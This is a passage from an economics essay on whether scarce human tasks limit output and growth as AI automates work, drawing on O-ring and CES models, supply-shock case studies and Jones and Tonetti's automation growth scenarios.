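The CES function measures how much of each task gets done. Quality works differently, because a second careless approval does not make up for the first. Michael Kremer's 1993 paper *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, models production in which every step has to succeed. The chance that a product is good therefore equals the success rates of all its steps multiplied together.

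If a process has 100 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the whole process succeeds 0.99^100 of the time, or about 37%. If perfect machines take over 99 of the steps and a person does the last one, still succeeding 99% of the time, the failure rate falls from 63% to 1%. The person causes every remaining failure, so better machines cannot reduce the rate further.

The human step has also become more valuable. Before the machines arrived, raising one person's success rate from 99% to 99.5% would have produced about two more good products in every thousand. Now it produces five more, because the other steps spoil fewer of the products that person gets right. Kremer's model supports the view that people matter more as the machines around them improve.

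This example gives much less support to the idea that people cap output. Perfect machines raise the number of good products by a factor of 2.7, and a perfect person would add only another 1%. A firm that can tolerate one failure in 100 could make a million products or a billion at that failure rate, provided it has enough people for the human step. That rate might be acceptable to an insurer, but it would not be to an airline.

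Multiplying the rates also assumes that steps fail independently and that nobody repairs a failure. If a second person catches and corrects 90% of the errors at each of the 100 original steps, each step succeeds 99.9% of the time and the whole process succeeds 90% of the time, without any machines. This checking adds human work to each product.

### Doing fewer tasks better

In Kremer's model, success rates stay the same when machines take over neighbouring steps. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) drop this assumption in *O-Ring Automation*. In their model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks, and the quality of each task rises with the time spent on it. Output is the product of these qualities. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better.

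The economics newsletter aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the model. A worker with h hours and n tasks spends h/n hours on each, and the quality of each is a·h/n, where a measures the worker's productivity. A machine does a task at a fixed quality, θ. If machines do k of the tasks, the worker has h/(n − k) hours for each of the others, so output is

θ^k × (a·h/(n − k))^(n − k)

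Suppose a claims handler does four tasks. Taking output with no machines as 1, the formula gives:

| Tasks that machines do | Output if machines match the worker's original quality | Output if machines are twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 32 |
| 4 | 1 | 16 |

In the middle column, the first machine more than doubles output even though it only matches the worker's original quality. It frees the worker to spend a third more time on each of the other three tasks and do each a third better, which multiplies output by (4/3)³, or about 2.4. Output would still rise if the machine had slightly less than half the worker's original quality.

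The last row is more surprising. Once machines do three of the four tasks, the worker spends the whole day on the fourth and does it four times as well as before. A machine that takes over this last task raises output only if it does the task better than the worker now does. If it is only twice as good as the worker was at first, output halves.

The gains from automating each task therefore cannot simply be added up, and a firm cannot decide on each machine separately. Suppose the unaided claims handler's output is worth $100 a day, and each machine is twice as good as the handler was and rents for $800 a day. One machine adds $374 a day, and two add $1,500 but cost $1,600, so the firm would lose money either way. Three add $3,100 and cost $2,400. Depending on the rent, the firm should rent three machines or none, and a small fall in the rent could move it from none to three. Gans and Goldfarb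 find that firms may need to adopt machines in such bundles even when the machines improve smoothly. They conclude that when tasks are complements, indices that add up the tasks AI could do overstate how many workers it will displace.

This model probably exaggerates the benefit of focus. It assumes that quality rises in proportion to time without limit, so spending twice as long on an approval makes it twice as good. In Kremer's version, quality is a success rate, so someone who already succeeds 99% of the time would gain little from extra time. The effect seems more plausible for open-ended work. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review documents and can take more care over strategy.

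Losing a task can also make a worker worse at the others. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, considers jobs in which doing one task improves a worker's performance at related ones. For example, an approver who reads the original forms may judge claims better than one who sees only summaries. In such jobs, automating the first few related tasks adds little or no output, because workers keep doing some of them for the practice. Automating the rest brings the larger gain. In the middle column of the table, by contrast, the first machines help most.

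In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model work as a sequence of steps and find that the gains from AI depend on how the steps suited to it cluster together, as well as on how many there are. In their data, AI is more likely to do a step if it also does the neighbouring ones. A plausible reason is that scattered steps require more handoffs. For example, software that does steps one, three and five of an insurance claim has to hand the claim back to a person twice.

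### Choosing to keep people

The last few tasks may also stay with people because automating them costs too much. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that chooses how accurate an AI system to build. More data, more computing and larger models make the system more accurate, but each further improvement costs more than the last. A more accurate system leaves people with less uncertainty to resolve, so they spend less time on the task. The firm stops paying for accuracy when the next improvement would cost more than the working time it saves.

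This gives three possible outcomes. If even a basic system costs more than it could save, people keep doing the whole task. If the savings exceed the cost of every improvement up to the accuracy the task requires, the firm automates the task fully. In between, the firm automates part of the task and pays people to do the rest. Li and colleagues argue that partial automation is common and often permanent, because going from good to near-perfect accuracy can cost many times as much as reaching good accuracy.

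Li and colleagues tested the model on computer vision tasks, such as inspecting products or reading scans. They identified 420 of these tasks in 263 occupations and surveyed 3,778 workers and other experts about how accurate each task had to be. For firms that build their own systems, automation was worthwhile for work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for these tasks, and most of the savings came from partial automation. When many firms share one system and split its development cost, automation is worthwhile for far more tasks, and firms that adopt it typically leave only a small part of the task to people. These figures depend on the technology and prices used in the study, which are changing quickly. The general argument is likely to last longer because it depends only on the last errors being the most expensive to remove.

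A simple version of the argument shows how the insurer could end up leaving 1% of claims to people. Suppose it handles 10 million claims a year, each human approval costs $1, and software that leaves a fraction u of claims to people costs $1,000/u a year, so halving that fraction doubles the software cost. Leaving 10% of claims to people costs $10,000 for software and $1 million for approvers. Leaving 0.1% costs $1 million for software and $10,000 for approvers. The cheapest choice is to leave 1%, which costs $100,000 for software and $100,000 for approvers.

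The 1% in this example is not a fixed feature of the work. If the insurer grows to a billion claims a year, the same software serves a hundred times as many claims, better software becomes worth buying, and the cheapest remainder falls to 0.1%. People then approve a million claims a year instead of 100,000, so human work has grown tenfold while output has grown a hundredfold. The human input still grows with output, but only as its square root. (If the last errors were even more expensive to remove, it would grow faster than that, though still more slowly than output.)

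If approvers become scarce and their price rises to $100, a firm that keeps people because they are cheaper can buy better software and send them a tenth as many claims. A firm that keeps people because the law requires it can only pay more or process fewer claims.

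## How far a scarce input can be replaced or worked around

An insurer that runs short of approvers has few options at first and more as time passes. If half of them are ill this morning, it can only ration the remaining approvers' time, perhaps by paying urgent claims first. Within a few months it can train new approvers, or rewrite its forms so that each approval takes less time. Within a few years it can change what it sells. For example, a storm policy that pays a fixed sum whenever a public weather station records winds above a certain speed leaves almost nothing for an approver to judge.

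The elasticity of substitution, σ, tends to rise the longer people have to adjust, which economists call the Le Chatelier principle. It may be close to zero over a week and above one over a decade. For example, Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, note that a factory probably cannot switch a glass-melting furnace from gas to fuel oil overnight but may well be able to do so given enough time.

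Much of the argument depends on this number, so two people who disagree about whether a small human input limits production may simply be thinking of different time periods.

### Ways round the approver

Replacing the approver with a program is the most complete solution, because it cuts the human work per claim to zero. If no program is good enough, the firm can simplify the approver's step, for instance by asking the approver only to confirm that the damage matches the policy.

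Standardising goes further, because it turns many separate judgements into one. If a committee decides that the firm will pay every claim under $500 for a broken windscreen, nobody has to consider the next million such claims individually. The committee's decision is a fixed human input that replaces one needed for every claim.

The firm can also hire more people to approve claims. Each claim still needs as much human work, so this helps only while there are qualified people to hire or train. Another option is to drop the approval requirement. If only a rule requires the approval, removing it is technically trivial, but the firm may first have to persuade a legislature, and the legislators may have had good reasons for the rule.

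### Estimates of σ

Jones and Tonetti base their preferred value of 0.3 on studies of how readily firms substitute capital for labour. They cite a 2022 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) in which Gechert and colleagues argue for a mean of 0.3. Oberfield and Raval (2021) put the elasticity at 0.5 to 0.7, and Young (2025) puts it at around 0.4 to 0.5. All these values are below one, so capital and labour are complements.

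However, the elasticity between capital and labour is different from the elasticity between tasks. Jones and Tonetti argue that the first is an upper bound on the second. Suppose the elasticity between tasks, σ, is 0.3, and wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines. If people and machines keep the tasks they already have, the ratio of machines to people rises by about 3%. But higher wages also make it worthwhile to give machines a few more tasks. If this raises the ratio by another 2%, an economist who sees only relative wages and the total numbers of machines and people will calculate an elasticity of 0.5, although σ is still 0.3.

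If this argument is right, a capital–labour elasticity of 0.3 means that σ is probably below 0.3, while by Oberfield and Raval's figures it could be as high as 0.7. Where σ falls in that range matters little when machines improve tenfold. But when people account for 1% of costs, infinitely productive machines would multiply output by 7 if σ is 0.3 and by about 46,000 if it is 0.7.

A low σ also does not mean that people are hard to replace. In Jones and Tonetti's model, σ determines how much a scarce human task holds back output while people still do it. It excludes the adjustment in which machines take over more tasks, which is how a program would replace the approver. How long people keep doing the task depends on how fast machines improve at it.

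### Computers' share of income

Jones and Tonetti also cite the share of American private business income that goes to computers. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though firms now have vastly more computing power. If computing were a good substitute for everything else, its share should have risen as it became cheap and plentiful. The CES function predicts a falling share when σ is below one.

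The fall in computers' share is much weaker evidence about how far σ is below one. If σ were 0.3 and computers kept doing the same tasks, doubling computing relative to output would cut their share by 80%. Their share fell about 30% since 2000, while computing power grew far more than twofold. Jones and Tonetti's model can explain the difference, because computers also took over new tasks, which pushes their share up. But a σ of 0.9 could explain the same figures without any new tasks, if computing grew about 25-fold relative to output.

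The fall also does not show that the income went to workers. Owners of other kinds of capital may have gained instead, because capital's overall share of income has risen in recent years.

### Japanese parts after the 2011 earthquake

Sudden shortages give more direct evidence about the short run. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake and a tsunami struck north-east Japan, and Japanese manufacturing output fell by roughly 15 percentage points within a month. Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (*Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*, 2015) used confidential American business and customs records to study what happened to factories that depended on Japanese parts.

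The researchers compared the American subsidiaries of Japanese companies with other multinational firms, which they weighted to match the subsidiaries in size and industry. Inputs from Japan made up nearly 22% of the subsidiaries' costs, compared with 1% at the other firms. The records contained no monthly output figures, so they used each firm's exports to Canada and Mexico as a proxy. For carmakers, they checked this proxy against plant-level production, which fell by a similar percentage. Japanese carmakers' American output was almost 60% below trend in May 2011 and had recovered by September.

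The subsidiaries' output fell by about the same percentage as their imported inputs, and without a lag. This suggests an elasticity near zero, but only if the firms kept their other inputs roughly constant. A firm that cut all its inputs by the same percentage would show the same pattern whatever its elasticity. Boehm and colleagues found that the firms had not significantly changed their American workforces, which makes that explanation unlikely.

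In direct estimates from the six months before and after the earthquake, the Japanese subsidiaries' elasticity of substitution was 0.2 between Japanese and other materials, and 0.03 between materials as a whole and the combination of capital and labour. With an elasticity as low as 0.03, a carmaker without the right part could do very little with extra workers or machines. The elasticity between materials was higher at the other firms, about 0.4 to 0.6.

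The figures are likely low partly because the subsidiaries bought most of these parts from within their own companies, and such parts are probably too specialised to buy elsewhere at short notice. This cannot be the whole explanation, because firms with essentially no internal trade still had an elasticity of about 0.4.

The episode is better evidence about rigidity than about small inputs, since 22% of costs is a large share. It was also short enough for the American factories to wait for their usual parts, because Japanese manufacturing was back to its trend by July. If the supply had never resumed, they might have found other suppliers or redesigned their products.

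### Germany without Russian gas

Natural gas was a much smaller input to the German economy, at about 1% of national spending, and the Russian supply did not come back. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany bought about 55% of its gas from Russia. The head of the chemical company BASF warned that a cutoff could destroy the country's prosperity. Studies funded by trade unions and business associations predicted that output would fall by 6% to 12%.

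Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022), in *What if?*, published a much milder forecast less than two weeks after the invasion. They assumed that power stations could switch to coal and that everyone else would have to manage with 30% less gas. A detailed model of trade between industries gave a loss below 1% of GDP. A simpler and more pessimistic calculation gave 2.2%, using an elasticity of 0.1, deliberately lower than the 0.2 to 0.4 found for households in earlier research. They published a range of 0.5% to 3%.

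The forecasts differed so much partly because an elasticity of substitution of zero has very different consequences from one slightly above zero. Moll and colleagues illustrate this with a CES production function in which gas has a weight of 1% and its supply falls by 20%. Output falls by 20% if the elasticity is zero, by 2.7% if it is 0.05, and by 0.2% if it is one.

Russia began cutting deliveries sharply in June 2022 and stopped the flow through its main pipeline to Germany at the end of August. Moll and Schularick, who had worked on the forecast, examined the results with Zachmann. From July 2022 to March 2023, the lost Russian gas equaled 41% of Germany's normal consumption for those months. Extra imports from other countries replaced 33 percentage points of this, and some of the available gas went into storage. Germany used 20% less gas than before, with industry cutting its use by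 26% and households by 17%.

GDP fell by 0.4% in the last quarter of 2022 and then stagnated. Production in energy-intensive industries fell by close to 20%, but output in other industries declined only slightly. If σ had been zero throughout the economy, total industrial production should have fallen by about 26%, as industry's gas use did.

Part of the explanation is that a factory could import products that take a lot of gas to make, such as ammonia, instead of making them, so it did not have to find a substitute for gas. Moll and colleagues cite an analysis by Mertens and Müller in which only 300 products accounted for about 90% of German industry's gas use, and these products are widely traded on the world market.

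Managers who said their own process could not run without gas may therefore have been right, even if they were wrong to conclude the same about the economy. Houthakker showed in 1955 that an economy can have an elasticity of substitution of one even if every firm in it has an elasticity of zero. When an input becomes expensive, customers buy less from firms that need a lot of it and more from firms that need little. Similarly, even if every insurer needed exactly one approval per claim, customers could respond to expensive approvals by switching to kinds of insurance that require fewer.

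The German case is an imperfect test. The country had several months to store gas before the cutoff, although Moll and colleagues calculate that its stores would still have been about 25% full at the end of winter if deliveries had stopped in March. Nobody knows how much GDP would have grown without the cutoff. GDP also leaves out some of the damage, since households become poorer when imported gas costs more, even if factories produce as much as before. Despite these problems, a loss of 12% would have been easy to see in the data.

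### When cost share is a poor guide

A small shortage of an input that accounts for 1% of spending can be nearly harmless, while a severe shortage of the same input can be disastrous, even if the elasticity of substitution (σ) stays the same. Baqaee and Farhi show that a complement takes up a larger share of spending as it becomes scarce, as oil did in the 1970s, so each further unit lost does more damage than the one before.

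Bachmann and colleagues used a variant of this result to make quick estimates for gas. The percentage loss is roughly the average of the input's spending share before and after the shock, multiplied by the size of the cut. The size is measured in logarithms, so a 30% cut counts as 0.36. If a cut of that size raises the share from 1.2% to 4.8%, the average share is 3% and the loss is about 1%. Using only the original share, as Hulten's theorem does, would give 0.4%. The actual share of gas in German spending roughly quadrupled, from about 1% to 4%.

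The same formula helps rule out extreme forecasts. A 30% cut in gas could reduce national spending by 12% through this mechanism alone only if gas took up about two-thirds of all spending after the cut.

The CES function shows how quickly the damage can grow. For an input with 1% of costs, and with all other inputs unchanged, output falls by these amounts:

| Cut in the input | Loss of output at σ = 0.05 | at σ = 0.3 | at σ = 1 |
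|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.011% | 0.010% | 0.010% |
| 20% | 2.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 36% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 87% | 39% | 2.3% |

The cost share gives the right answer in the top row, where σ hardly matters, but it is almost useless without σ in the bottom row. So the fact that Germany suffered little harm with 20% less gas does not show that it could have managed with 50% less.

Baqaee and Farhi find a similar effect over long periods. US sectors with slow productivity growth made up a rising share of sales between 1948 and 2014. They estimate that this and related effects reduced total productivity growth over the period by 20 percentage points.

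### Six absent air traffic controllers

Good natural experiments on scarce human work are rarer than those on scarce goods such as gas and car parts. One small case comes from the American government shutdown of 2018–19, when air traffic controllers had to work without pay for 35 days. Theodorou (2019) reported for ABC News that six of the 13 controllers scheduled to work at a centre in the Washington area on 25 January 2019 called out. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) described a "slight increase in sick leave" there and at a second centre in Jacksonville, Florida.

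These centres handle high-altitude traffic, so the absences affected airports far away. According to NYCAviation's *What Did and Didn’t Happen at LaGuardia Today?* (2019), the centres combined sectors of airspace, so they could handle fewer planes. When more flights were due to pass through than the remaining controllers could manage, the FAA held planes on the ground. Shortly after 9 a.m. it stopped all flights bound for LaGuardia Airport in New York.

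More than half of LaGuardia's flights that day were late or cancelled. Newsday reported more than 580 delays, which averaged over an hour, and at least 47 cancellations, about one in 13 of the affected flights. A longer shortage would probably have led to more cancellations, since airlines can postpone flights for a few hours but not indefinitely.

Nobody could train new controllers that morning. WHYY's *Trump reopens government operations as FAA reports ‘sick leaves’ causing flight delays* reports that the FAA immediately responded by adding staff, rerouting traffic and increasing the spacing between planes. The FAA lifted the LaGuardia stop within hours. The system may have had little spare capacity, since the number of controllers was at a 30-year low, according to Heber Valley Radio's *Flights delayed in New York and Florida due to air traffic control*.

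The government reopened the same day. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the controllers may have helped end the shutdown, and that airlines were again preparing for delays when another began in October 2025. This kind of shortage is unusually easy to reverse because trained controllers exist and the government can resume paying them. If they had left for other jobs, the FAA would have had to find and train replacements.

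One morning's traffic is too little data to estimate an elasticity, especially without figures for how many flights the Washington centre handled. But the case shows that a few absences can disrupt a large system when the remaining staff cannot safely take on the extra work.

### When the scarce input is people

Automation usually makes human work scarce by expanding the software around it, rather than by cutting the supply of an input as an earthquake or a shutdown does. In the CES function, the effect on prices and cost shares depends on the ratio between the inputs, so a tenfold increase in drafting with the same number of approvers makes approval as scarce, relative to drafting, as losing 90% of the approvers would. Output rises with more drafting and falls with fewer approvers, but the incentive to work around the approvers is the same.

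The ratio could therefore change far more than it did in any of these episodes. Germany had to manage with 20% less gas, and the Washington centre lost just under half of one shift. Such small or brief shortages are weak evidence of what σ would be after a thousandfold increase in software.

Human work also differs from gas in where extra supplies can come from. Germany made up most of its lost gas by buying from other countries. One insurer can likewise hire approvers from its rivals, but if every insurer needs more at once, the industry has to train new ones. For a job that requires a licence, substitution may be harder for the industry than for a single firm, the reverse of Houthakker's result.

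A single elasticity is also misleading when the law requires a human approver. The firm must obtain an approval for every claim, however expensive approvals become, so σ is effectively zero until the law changes. If legislators then allow software to approve claims, it can replace the approver completely. A forecast based on past responses to wages would not predict this jump in σ or its timing.

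People, unlike car parts, can also stretch to cover more work. An approver can stay late, skim a file or accept a draft without reading it. The Cigna doctors still formally reviewed the claims they denied, but they avoided most of the delay of a careful review. Rules that require a human step may therefore limit output much less than they appear to, but with a loss of the judgement they were meant to protect. The FAA had less room to do this, because controllers who handled too many planes might have caused a collision.

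How far firms can adapt will depend heavily on the speed of change. If an insurer's software becomes ten times as productive over ten years, the firm can retrain staff, standardise small claims and lobby for different rules. If the same improvement arrives in a month, most of those options are too slow, and the insurer may have to slow the software to the pace of its approvers, much as the FAA held planes on the ground.

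## Growth when the human share shrinks but does not reach zero

If the insurer's software improves for decades while its approvers barely improve, the approvers become a growing share of its costs. Suppose approval is 1% of costs today, σ is 0.5 and the number of approvers never changes. The amount of machine work grows by 10% a year, and each approver gets 0.5% more done every year. The CES function then gives these figures:

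| Years from now | Approvers' share of cost | Output compared with today | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 | 9.9% |
| 25 | 9% | 10 | 9.1% |
| 50 | 48% | 62 | 5.2% |
| 75 | 90% | 131 | 1.4% |
| 100 | 99% | 163 | 0.6% |

Output growth is the average of the rate at which the machine work grows and the rate at which people improve, weighted by cost share, so it starts close to the first rate and ends close to the second. It stays above 9% for 25 years, and output is more than 100 times its original level before growth falls below 2%.

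The economist William Baumol described this drift in 1967. He divided the economy into activities where output per hour keeps rising, such as manufacturing, and activities where it hardly rises, such as live music. A quintet needs five players for as long as the piece lasts, however productive factories become. Musicians could take other jobs, so their pay has to rise roughly in line with pay elsewhere, and concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. If people still want about as many concerts, a growing share of spending and work goes to the activities where productivity hardly rises. Economic growth then falls towards the rate of productivity growth in those activities.

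The rising cost share, which economists call the Baumol effect, depends on σ being below one. If σ were above one in the table, the insurer would spend a growing share of its money on software, and growth would rise towards 10%.

### Automation can offset the drift

The table assumes that people keep the same tasks for a century. If machines take over some of those tasks, people can concentrate on the rest. If σ is 0.3 and machine work keeps pace, automating half of the remaining human tasks multiplies output per worker by about 2.7, according to the earlier formula for moving workers.

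Cutting the human share of tasks from 2% to 1% raises output per worker by the same proportion as cutting it from 20% to 10%. If the share halves every 40 years, it never reaches zero, and output per worker can therefore grow by about 2.5% a year indefinitely, even if nobody gets any better at any task.

Aghion and colleagues treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that began more than 200 years ago. As Jones and Tonetti summarise their model, bottlenecks may limit the effect of automation on growth, but growth can become explosive if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. Growth is explosive when its rate rises so quickly that income in the model would become infinite by a definite date. Full automation makes this possible because no remaining task has to improve at a human pace. Machines can produce more machines, and research done by machines makes each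 one more productive.

Jones and Tonetti's estimates suggest that automation has offset the Baumol effect in the United States since 1950. They estimate that people did 67% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 19% in 2023, a fall of about 1.7% a year. They calculate that if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, capital would have received almost none of the income by 2023, instead of 42%. At least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity, which is output growth that extra workers and machines do not explain, would not have happened.

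### A model in which growth speeds up automation

Jones and Tonetti use this history to model a future in which the speed of automation depends on economic output. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, which adds to a stock of ideas. Ideas become harder to find as the stock grows, so research spending has to grow by 3% a year to keep the stock growing by 1% a year.

A larger stock of ideas makes both machines and people more productive, but it helps machines much more. In the version that follows the history of American private business, a 1% increase in the stock raises machines' productivity by 4.1% at every task and people's by 0.5%. Machines start out much better at some tasks than at others, so the tasks can be ranked from easiest to hardest for machines.

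Firms give a task to machines once machines can do it more cheaply. Suppose a program can approve a claim for $1.50 and a person can do it for $1. If the program's productivity grows 3.6 percentage points a year faster than the person's, the program becomes cheaper after about 11 years. If wages also rise by 2% a year relative to the cost of machines, the program becomes cheaper after about seven years.

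A firm saves nothing at the moment it switches approval from a person to a program, because the two cost the same at that point. It gains afterwards, as approval starts to improve as fast as machines do. Higher output then funds more research and more machines, which lead to more automation. Jones and Tonetti call this a flywheel effect. In their model, research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so automating the production of goods also automates research.

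### Three possible futures for the last human tasks

Past data cannot show whether machines will eventually do the hardest tasks, so Jones and Tonetti simulate three possibilities.

If machines can never do some tasks, growth speeds up for decades and then slows. Machine work eventually becomes so plentiful that only the human tasks limit output. Growth falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year, and people receive nearly all the income. Their examples of tasks likely to stay human for at least several decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night.

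If machines become cheaper than people at every task by some date, growth explodes. Capital then receives all the income, because production no longer needs human labor.

If the human share of tasks keeps falling towards zero without reaching it, capital's share of income settles at a little over a third. What happens to growth depends on how strongly the flywheel feeds on itself, which Jones and Tonetti measure with a number they call Φ (phi). If Φ is below one, growth in income per person settles at

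long-run growth = Φn / (1 − Φ)

where n is the growth rate of the population. They put Φ at 0.95 for the historical pattern and n at 1%, which gives long-run growth of 19% a year. The human input therefore still has to grow for income to keep growing at that rate, but income grows 19 times as fast as the population. If the population stopped growing, growth in income would eventually fade towards zero.

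If Φ is above one, growth explodes even with a constant population. In a simple equation with Φ at 2, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Starting from growth of 2% a year, the first doubling takes 25 years, the second takes 12.5, and infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. No real economy could do this, because it would run out of energy and materials, which the equation leaves out.

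### Two calibrations

Jones and Tonetti run the model under two assumptions about how fast machines improve. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points.

Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if the historical pattern continues, according to the introduction to the March 2026 version of their paper, although the labels on their growth chart seem to put 2.5% nearer 2060. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. The three possible futures look the same for about 75 years, so for most of this century no one could tell from growth statistics whether humans would always do some tasks.

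Under the computer-industry pattern, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. The modeled economy starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual American rate, so the calibration describes a break from the past that has not yet appeared in growth statistics.

Jones gave newer figures in slides dated 1 May 2026, which rename the faster scenario "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip:

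| | Historical pattern, March | Historical pattern, May | Computer-industry pattern, March | Computer-industry pattern, May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 2.0% | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| Growth around 2040 | 2.2% | 2.3% | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| Income per person around 2040, compared with the old trend | 1.03 times | 1.04 times | 2.4 times | 3.2 times |

The historical pattern hardly changed between the two versions, but income in the faster scenario now reaches 23.5 times the old trend by about 2050, instead of 7.4 times. Bayesian Investor, who wrote after hearing Jones speak, gives σ as 0.2 instead of the 0.3 in the March paper, so Jones and Tonetti may have revised σ too.

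### How much depends on the measurements

The share of tasks that machines have taken over is the least reliable number in the calibration. To estimate it, Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and compiles reports, to list at least 100 essential tasks for each industry that people could in principle do. They then asked it how far machines had taken over each task in a given year and averaged the answers. They call this a "heroic measurement" and plan to repeat it many times to see how much the results vary.

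If the true rate of automation was half the rate ChatGPT reported, much of the historical argument fails. In private business, the estimate of how much faster machines improved than people would fall from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1. Lowering σ to 0.1 matters less, because freezing automation in 1950 would still have removed at least 57% of productivity growth.

The long-run forecast is even more sensitive. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula for Φ, in which x is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year:

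Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%

With x at 1.7% and σ at 0.3, Φ is just below one. Raising σ alone to 0.5 gives a Φ of 1.3, and growth explodes. Halving x instead gives a Φ of 0.57, and growth settles at about 1.3% a year. Evidence on σ and on past automation cannot distinguish between these outcomes.

The numbers in the March paper are not fully consistent. Jones and Tonetti put capital's long-run share of income at about 36%, which gives their Φ of 0.95. But the parameters they list imply a share of 41%, which would raise Φ to 1.13 and make growth explode on the historical pattern too. They warn that the draft is preliminary and its numbers may change.

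### When people keep only inessential work

A shrinking human share has very different consequences if the remaining work is not essential. Restrepo's model assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as making it feasible for computers to do all economically valuable work. In slides on the model, Restrepo gives the total amount of any one kind of work as

work done = L + Q/α

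Here L is the work people do, Q is the computing power firms devote to it, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human work.

As computing power grows, scarce bottleneck work (work essential to continued growth) becomes more valuable, so firms have more reason to spend computing power on it. As long as α is finite for every kind of bottleneck work, there is eventually enough computing power to automate all of it. Restrepo finds that people may still do some supplementary work, but their work no longer limits growth. Output becomes a weighted sum of computing power and human work, and growth comes from the expansion of computing.

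Suppose all the human work in an economy produces as much as 100 units of computing power, so total output equals computing power plus 100. People produce half of output when there are 100 units of computing power, 1% when there are 9,900, and 0.01% when there are 999,900. Total wages stay at 100. Labour's share of income approaches zero because the rest of the economy grows, and output's growth rate approaches that of computing power.

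The human share of the work can be tiny in both Jones and Tonetti's model and Restrepo's, but it limits growth only in the first. In Jones and Tonetti's case where some essential tasks always stay human, those tasks hold growth to 0.5% a year, and people eventually receive nearly all the income. In Restrepo's model, human work does not hold growth back, and people receive almost none of the income. Their wages stop rising because no employer needs to pay more for human work than it would cost to reproduce that work with computers.

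People might keep doing some tasks because nobody has enough reason to automate them. Restrepo, quoted in Fortune (2026), suggests that this may be true of much of today's work, because computing power may go to more critical problems, such as reducing existential risks. At the insurer, a person might still phone customers to reassure them after an accident. If the firm can pay claims without the call, the number of staff making these calls does not limit how many claims it can handle.

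In *Discussion*, their response to the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) summarise its answer by saying that AGI separates economic growth from human labour. This result holds only if α is finite for all bottleneck work and computing power grows far enough. A law requiring a human approver makes α infinite for approval, so the result does not apply to an insurer whose customers have no other way to buy insurance.

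### Research aimed at the remaining bottlenecks

Coey objects that Jones and Tonetti assume a single stock of ideas, which raises the productivity of machines at every task by the same percentage. In practice, firms would direct research at the tasks that limited their output. In the insurer's table, approvers account for 90% of costs after 75 years. Making approval 10% more productive would then cut costs by about 8%, while the same improvement in the software would cut them by about 1%.

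But a strong incentive does not guarantee success. In the American data that Baqaee and Farhi studied, the reward for improving slow-growing sectors grew as those sectors took up a rising share of sales, but their productivity still lagged. Coey's objection is more convincing if AI makes research on stubborn problems easier. Coey suggests that it might, by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments.

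Coey also points out that AI may help people do bottleneck tasks without replacing them. Jones and Tonetti assume that human productivity grows 0.5% a year, a figure they chose by introspection to fit the low values in their historical data. If some tasks always stay human, the whole economy eventually grows at that rate. If better tools made electricians and carers 3% more productive every year, growth would fall only to 3%. The difference between 0.5% and 3% productivity growth matters more in the long run than whether people keep 3% or 5% of the tasks.

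Coey raised a related objection on 11 March 2026, arguing that a single stock of ideas cannot represent AI research that speeds up further AI research in particular. The objection was to a version of Jones and Tonetti's analysis that put output only 4% above its old trend in 2040. The computer-industry calibration they added later that month partly answers the criticism by letting machines everywhere improve faster, but it still has only one stock of ideas. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* instead models a network of research sectors, in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Automating research can then offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas through feedback between the sectors and through higher output, which pays for more research.

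*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) describes how machines could get better at an economy's bottleneck tasks without anyone planning it. In the model, each task produces data as a by-product, and the data make machines better at that task. When tasks are strong complements, the ones that machines still do badly must continue to be done, so their data accumulate and machines eventually take over nearly all of them. Complementarity therefore helps to remove the constraint that human tasks place on growth, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model it makes that constraint serious.

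Whether this happens depends on how quickly extra data become less useful. If tasks are easier to substitute and the value of extra data falls slowly enough, machines do more of the tasks they already do well, and people may keep the others permanently. But if data from one task also help with others, and chains of such links connect the whole economy, the economy becomes almost fully automated in the long run, whatever the value of σ.

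Farboodi and colleagues find that, with a fixed amount of capital, the human share of tasks falls as a power of time, so each halving takes longer than the one before. For example, a share proportional to 1/t might fall from 20% in year 10 to 10% in year 20, 5% in year 40 and 2.5% in year 80. Machines could do the remaining tasks, but people keep them because human labor is cheaper. When the economy can also accumulate capital, growth still explodes in finite time while wages stagnate.

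### Faster automation and general-purpose robots

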